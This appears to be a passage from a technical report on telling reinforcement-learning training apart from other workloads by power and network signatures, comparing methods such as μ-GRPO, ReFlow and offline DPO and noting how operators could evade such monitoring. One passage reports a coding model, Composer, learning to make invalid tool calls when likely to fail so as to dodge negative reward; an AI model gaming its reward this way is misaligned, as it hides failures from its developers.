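Developers regularly test a model during training, often by having it generate answers to a fixed set of questions. If the same chips do both jobs, training stops, the new weights go to the generation software, the answers finish one by one, and training resumes. All four marks are present. Even the timing dependence looks real, because a slow answer delays the next update, but the delay occurs only because the chips are busy.

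Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with pauses for evaluation differs from RL because the model never trains on the answers it generates. A power or utilisation trace cannot show that directly, but the amount of generation gives some indication. Synchronous GRPO generates one answer for each answer it trains on. Liu and colleagues prepared some of their student models with SFT on 384,000 examples, in 3,000 updates. Their mathematics evaluation has 143 questions with 16 answers each, 2,288 in total. If an SFT run of this size paused for that evaluation every 200 updates, it would generate 34,320 answers, about 9% of the number of examples it trained on.

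If the examples and answers are equally long, the minimum times in the earlier worked example imply that decode would take roughly 15% as long as training in the SFT run and 160% as long in RL. The percentage would usually be even smaller in pre-training, because it uses so much text. A run with very little decode is therefore unlikely to be RL, unless it reuses its answers many times.

Heavy use of decode doesn't prove that a workload is RL, because a developer may evaluate a great deal. RL can also spend relatively little time on decode if its inputs are long and its answers short. If evaluation runs on separate chips, the training pool never has to wait, but new weights are still sent repeatedly to a generator. The network traffic then resembles that of RL, except that there is no large flow of answers back to the trainer. The absence of that flow would be hard to establish, because text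 takes up so little bandwidth.

The detector that labels each phase can also mislabel evaluation. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* warns that bulk evaluation repeats synchronous forward passes and data transfers, so it may have a rhythm like that of training. The paper suggests keeping a list of known harmless rhythms at each facility but notes that an operator who knew the list could imitate one of them. A list of declared evaluation schedules would have the same weakness, because an operator could time RL steps to match it.

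### A serving fleet beside a training job

A chatbot service running beside an unrelated fine-tuning job can resemble asynchronous RL. Unlike in asynchronous RL, the serving chips receive no weights from the training job, and a delay in one pool of chips does not affect the other.

The same arrangement can also be RL. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor trains its coding model, Composer, partly on users' reactions. Cursor serves a version of the model, turns those reactions into rewards, updates the weights and deploys the result after automated tests. Each cycle uses billions of tokens and takes about five hours, so new weights can reach the serving fleet four or five times a day.

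In this case, the rollouts are ordinary customer requests. They arrive at all hours, so there is no batch drain, and the fleet keeps serving while training runs. Training has to wait for users to react, usually for up to an hour, but that delay would be hard to find in a trace. Weight return is the only signature likely to remain.

Even that signature can appear without RL. A company could fine-tune its chatbot on purchased data and deploy an update every few hours. To distinguish this from RL, an inspector would have to know whether the training data included the model's own replies.

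Jackson and colleagues report modest gains from the method in a test on live users. The share of the model's edits that stayed in the customer's code rose by 2.28%, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The company keeps the cycle short so that training uses answers from the current model or one very close to it. A much longer cycle would be less conspicuous, but Jackson and colleagues expect training on older answers to be harder and more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

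### RL in four stages

Operators can also make the loop very slow. *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?* (Tian, Xie and Wei, 2026) introduces μ-GRPO, where μ is the number of updates between rounds of generation. In the paper's tests, standard GRPO makes four updates per round, so a run of 4,096 updates has 1,024 rounds. μ-GRPO makes 1,024 updates per round and needs only four rounds.

By the end of a stage, the policy has moved far from the one that generated the answers. GRPO's usual limit on the probability ratio then excludes a growing share of tokens from the update, and accuracy levels off early. Allowing ratios from 0 to 5, instead of 0.8 to 1.2, restores early progress, but the run later collapses.

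Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to below-average answers that contain a token the policy has since made extremely unlikely. The policy would now hardly ever generate the text that follows such a token, but the update still changes that text's probabilities. μ-GRPO uses the looser limit and drops these answers from the update.

The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics tests and the total time on four H200 chips. The middle column shows results for the same four stages without the two changes.

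| Model | Standard GRPO | Four stages, unmodified GRPO | μ-GRPO | Hours, standard and μ-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 22.6% | 18.3% | 22.9% | 22.7 and 18.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 47.3% | 41.8% | 48.0% | 23.7 and 18.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-1.7B | 29.5% | 25.5% | 29.7% | 20.5 and 12.4 |
| Qwen3-Base-8B | 50.3% | 41.2% | 48.2% | 58.2 and 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 66.1% | 60.2% | 68.6% | 61.9 and 51.3 |

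μ-GRPO matched or beat standard GRPO on four of the five models and was faster on all of them. On a coding test it scored 38.6% against 39.3%, in less than half the time. An operator could therefore adopt it just to save money.

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, standard GRPO repeated its cycle of generation and training about every 83 seconds, while each μ-GRPO stage had about 70 minutes of generation followed by more than three hours of training. A one-hour trace of μ-GRPO would therefore contain at most one switch between generation and training. The first stage uses the starting weights, so updated weights return to the generator only three times in the whole run.

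Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 46.1% with only two stages and 45.7% with one, which is 1.6 points below standard GRPO. The one-stage run generates all its answers at the start, then trains on them for 4,096 updates without sending new weights back for generation, so on the hardware it is generate-then-fine-tune.

That small loss is the strongest evidence that an operator could run RL without leaving any sign of the loop, but it comes from one model and one type of task. Tian and colleagues report the best checkpoint of each run, chosen by its score on the same tests, so differences of one or two points mean little. None of the models had more than eight billion parameters.

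They also tested an asynchronous version with two chips for generation and two for training. The generators received new weights periodically, and answers could be up to 1,024 updates old. The training chips spent 0.6% of their time waiting, compared with 24.2% under asynchronous GRPO, and accuracy was nearly the same (47.7% against 47.9%). The training chips still sent weights to the generators, but they waited so little that a monitor could hardly use the waiting to link the two pools.

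### Training on replayed answers

*ReFlow* instead weakens the link between generation and training by using some answers more than once. As in AReaL, generators put finished answers in a store, but here the training software can put them back after using them. If new answers arrive too slowly to fill a batch, the software adds used ones. In the paper's experiments, reused answers could make up at most half of a batch and counted half as much as new ones in the update. The store kept only answers from the latest two versions of the policy.

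The training pool therefore spends much less time waiting. With an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 GPUs, the trainers were idle 15.5% of the time, versus 55.8% in a comparable asynchronous system, and the generators were idle only 0.2% of the time. A slow answer no longer has to delay the next update, so a monitor would find it harder to detect delays that pass from one pool to the other.

ReFlow still sends new weights to the generators every few updates, because old answers soon stop being useful. In one of the paper's experiments, reusing a fixed share of the previous step's answers without ReFlow's safeguards slowed learning and left the model worse. With the safeguards, ReFlow reached training rewards similar to those of other systems, and did so sooner. These rewards are scores on the training tasks, not on separate tests, so they could fail to reflect a loss of quality elsewhere.

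Replay also makes the amount of generation a weaker test for RL. At ReFlow's limit, a run has to generate only one new answer for every two it trains on. An inspector would have to allow for this before concluding that a run had generated too little to be RL.

### Preference data from the start

Offline preference optimisation generates no text during training. Its common form, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), uses pairs of better and worse answers that exist before training starts. DPO derives from RL with human feedback, but whether it counts as RL depends partly on how the term is used.

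DPO can also train on freshly generated answers, so it can be used to measure what the loop itself contributes. In *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with DPO and varied how often the generator received new weights, with separate runs for mathematics and instruction following. For instruction following, the table gives the length-adjusted share of replies that a judge model preferred to a baseline model's.

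| Method | Weights return | Math500 | NuminaMath | Instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | – | 47.4% | 33.9% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | Never | 53.7% | 36.4% | 53.2% |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 100 updates | 58.9% | 39.3% | – |
| Semi-online DPO | Every 10 updates | 57.2% | 39.4% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | Every update | 58.7% | 39.6% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | Every update | 58.1% | 38.8% | 75.2% |

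Offline DPO improved results about half as much as online DPO on all three tests. On mathematics, returning the weights every 100 updates worked as well as returning them after every update. In these experiments, having a loop mattered much more than its speed or the choice between DPO and GRPO.

*Humanline* (2025) suggests that changing the training objective can make up some of the loss from using offline data. With answers from the better of two source models, the new objective raised offline DPO from 56.6% to 67.5% on a length-adjusted comparison, against 66.5% for online DPO. Without that adjustment, online DPO still led by 74.2% to 61.4%. With answers from the weaker source model, the new objective reached only 56.3% on the adjusted measure. An offline version of GRPO with the same change matched online GRPO in less than a sixth of the time.

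*Humanline* could also produce a false sign of RL. The method repeatedly copies new weights to the reference model, and in the GRPO version this copying takes almost half of the training time. A monitor would record weights moving to a model that only runs forward passes, but that model generates no text.

Estimates of the loss in performance from generating all the answers in advance therefore vary widely. One-off RFT gained almost nothing in Chaudhry's experiment, offline DPO gained about half as much as the online version, and one-stage μ-GRPO came within 1.6 points of standard GRPO. The experiments differ in task, amount of data and objective. The two results closest to online training both come from methods designed to cope with old answers, so the loss may keep shrinking as those methods improve.

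### All the cases against the four marks

In the table, an asterisk means that the entry is inferred from the method's design.

| Workload | Alternation | Weight return | Timing dependence | Batch drain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synchronous GRPO on shared chips | Every step | Every step | Strong | Every step |
| Fully asynchronous GRPO | None* | Every one or few updates | Weak* | None or staggered* |
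| On-policy distillation on shared chips | Every step* | Every step | Strong* | Every step* |
| RFT in three rounds | Three rounds | Twice | Between rounds | Once per round* |
| Training with evaluation on shared chips | At every evaluation* | At every evaluation* | Apparent* | At every evaluation* |
| Serving fleet beside unrelated fine-tuning | None* | None* | None* | None* |
| Real-time RL on customer traffic | None* | About every five hours | Training waits for users | None* |
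| μ-GRPO, four stages | Four stages | Three times | Between stages | Once per stage* |
| μ-GRPO, one stage | One switch | None | Training waits once | Once* |
| ReFlow | Rare, when chips change roles* | Every few updates | Weak | Weak* |
| Offline preference optimisation | None | None | None | None |
| Generate-then-fine-tune | One switch | None | Training waits once | Once* |

Weight return is the most consistent sign of methods that keep learning from new answers, but it can happen as often as every update or as rarely as twice in a run. Alternation and batch drain depend mostly on where the operator places the work. Training with evaluation has entries that match those of synchronous GRPO, which could lead to false alarms. One-stage μ-GRPO has entries that match those of generate-then-fine-tune, which would let some RL go undetected.

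### What a rule could use the marks for

The marks identify a loop in which a model generates text, learns from it and generates again with the new weights. GRPO does this, as do on-policy distillation and repeated RFT. A rule could reasonably cover this loop instead of RL. Lanchantin and colleagues found that DPO with the loop performed about as well as GRPO and much better than DPO without it. If the concern is what repeated learning from a model's own output can achieve, the name of the algorithm matters little, and an operator could not escape a rule about the loop by calling the run distillation or fine-tuning.

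Such a rule would need a minimum number of returns. A minimum of two would cover RFT in three rounds and probably much of ordinary model development, while a minimum of a hundred would exempt μ-GRPO. The rule would also cover work that seems harmless, such as an LMSYS experiment in which distillation taught a model to reason more briefly, without any task reward and with no change in performance. But exempting distillation would leave a large gap, because a monitor would struggle to tell it from GRPO.

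Hardware signatures don't show what the model is learning, which is the case against relying on them. In Chaudhry's GRPO runs that differed only in the reward, accuracy rose from 67.3% to 78.7% when the reward was for correct answers. It fell to 63.7% when the reward was for stating an answer in the right form, and to 47.7% when the reward was random. The runs produced different amounts of text, but an inspector couldn't infer the reward from that.

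Small changes to a reward can also change a model's behaviour significantly. Jackson and colleagues originally discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call. The model learned to make such calls when it was likely to fail a task, because this avoided a negative reward. The company fixed the problem by counting those calls as failures, which left the loop of serving, training and deployment unchanged.

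Hardware signatures don't identify the task either. *ReFlow* uses one system to train models on mathematics problems and to train coding agents that write and revise programs over several turns. Long waits during generation may suggest an agent, but a slow external judge can cause them too. Tool sandboxes running on CPUs are a separate clue, though Liu and colleagues also use a sandbox just to test single coding answers.

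How much this limitation matters depends on the rule's purpose. An inspector enforcing a limit on the loop itself could use the marks as evidence if they could rule out evaluation and accepted that some RL would go undetected. Under a rule about autonomous agents or particular rewards, the inspector could at most use the marks to choose which runs to examine, and would then need the reward code, the training tasks or samples of the rollouts.
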